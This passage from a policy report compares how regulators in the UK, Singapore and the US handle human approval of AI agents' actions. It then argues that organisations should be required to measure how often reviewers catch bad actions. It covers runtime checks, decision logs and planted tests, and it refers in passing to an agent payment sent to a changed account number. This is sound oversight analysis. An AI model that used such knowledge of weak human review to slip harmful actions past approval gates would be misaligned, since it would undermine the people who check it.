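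These expectations may become firmer. Guidance on agents is due in spring 2027, according to Malcolm's November ICO blog post, *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (2026). The ICO must also write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Ordinary guidance isn't binding, but courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026).

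### Finance in Singapore and the United States

Of the official documents discussed here, Singapore's best fits the Harlow payment. On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). MAS developed it with banks and financial technology companies, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026). The framework is aimed at agents that act on their own. Fintech News Singapore's examples of such actions include initiating payments, submitting trading orders and approving credit applications.

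"Runtime" means while the agent is working. SAFR covers what an agent is authorised to do, how a bank assesses each proposed action before it runs, and what records the bank keeps in case the result is unintended. It also covers when to involve a person and what to record for each decision, according to WongPartnership's *MAS publishes industry white paper on safeguards for AI agents*. For the Harlow payment, a runtime check could have flagged the changed account number.

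A record of each decision would be useful to an investigator if it were tamper-evident and included what the reviewer saw, and it could show signs of reflexive approval. But rules about when to involve a person don't establish whether that person catches problems. SAFR isn't binding either, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

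US bank regulators, by contrast, left agents out of their guidance. On 17 April, the Federal Reserve issued its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It replaced 2011 guidance on how banks should test and monitor the models they rely on. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and says a bank's own risk management should determine suitable controls for tools outside the guidance. Banks are therefore still expected to control their agents, but the guidance gives them no specific instructions about logs or reviewers.

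Some of the excluded methods would suit an approval gate well, and a bank could apply them to its reviewers. SR 26-2 recommends comparing a model's outputs with what later happened, setting performance thresholds in advance and investigating when results drift. It also suggests using such comparisons to evaluate expert judgement where a model's design depends heavily on that judgement.

Even if the guidance had covered agents, it would not have created a strict duty. It is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank that departs from it won't face criticism for that alone, though regulators can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. Hsu, a former acting Comptroller of the Currency, and his colleagues argue that excluding agents made an existing problem worse, because regulators lack a shared vocabulary for discussing agents with banks. In July, the agencies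 were still planning to ask the industry for information on generative and agentic AI, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

### Should the law require a measured catch rate?

None of these regimes requires an organisation to measure its reviewers' catch rate.

| Regime | Could an outsider reconstruct one decision? | Would it reveal a reviewer who approves everything? | Is a catch rate required? |
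|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Partly. Authorities can demand logs, but the logs may leave out the approval | Not reliably | No |
| EU data protection law | Partly. The organisation must be able to justify its claim that a person decided | Only if someone investigates | No |
| UK data protection law | Partly. Draft guidance asks for a record of the person's involvement | More likely, if the organisation monitors routine agreement | No, though the ICO suggests planted tests |
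| SAFR | Potentially, from the record of each decision | It could show warning signs | No, the framework is voluntary |
| SR 26-2 | No, agents are excluded | No | No |

Evidence on human review supports such a duty. In Anthropic's trial, testers stopped 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. A company whose reviewers performed the same way could still have trained them, given them authority and stored every click, and an inspector reading its paperwork could not distinguish it from a company whose reviewers catch 90%. The ICO's findings on recruitment are another reason not to rely on an organisation's own description of its review.

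EU rules already make screeners at many airports retrain if they score too low on projected images of weapons. Similar planted tests are cheap for an organisation with thousands of decisions a week, and they would give supervisors a warning before somebody is harmed.

The main argument against a duty is that companies could choose tests that give them good results. In the earlier example, clerks caught 19 of 20 duplicate invoices and 13 of 20 changed bank details. The company could truthfully report 95%, 65% or 80%, depending on whether it tested duplicates, bank details or both. The duty would also have to cover false alarms, or clerks could score 100% by rejecting everything.

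A legal minimum would also cause problems because samples are small. Suppose a law required a score of at least 80% each quarter and an office ran 40 tests. A team with a true catch rate of exactly 80% would fail by chance in about 41% of quarters, while a team with a true rate of 70% would pass in about 11%.

A duty that applied only where a person approves each action could also discourage human review. A UK employer could avoid it by letting the agent decide alone and applying the safeguards for automated decisions. That might be an improvement for some tasks, but it would work against the duty's aim of strengthening oversight.

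Reviewers also have reason to object, because a legal duty would give employers an excuse to watch them more closely. The AI Act offers some protection, because it classes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk. A company that used AI to score its reviewers would have to meet the Act's requirements for that system as well. Those requirements wouldn't apply if a manager scored reviewers without AI, for example in a spreadsheet.

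Most of these objections are to setting a pass mark or judging individuals, and a law could require measurement without doing either. An organisation that puts a high volume of serious decisions through an approval step would report its team's catch rate and false alarm rate, the uncertainty range for each, and the number and kinds of tests used. The duty would cover the whole approval step, including any automated check, so it would still apply if the organisation removed the human reviewer. Supervisors could supply some of the test cases to limit cherry-picking, and small offices could have a sample of their decisions re-reviewed instead.

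In the Business Times, MongoDB's Wei You Pan points out that there is no single formula for assessing whether a checkpoint works. It therefore makes sense to start with a few fields where people agree on what counts as a bad decision, such as payments, where sending money to a fraudster's account is clearly a mistake. Hiring would be much harder, because two competent managers can disagree about whom to reject.
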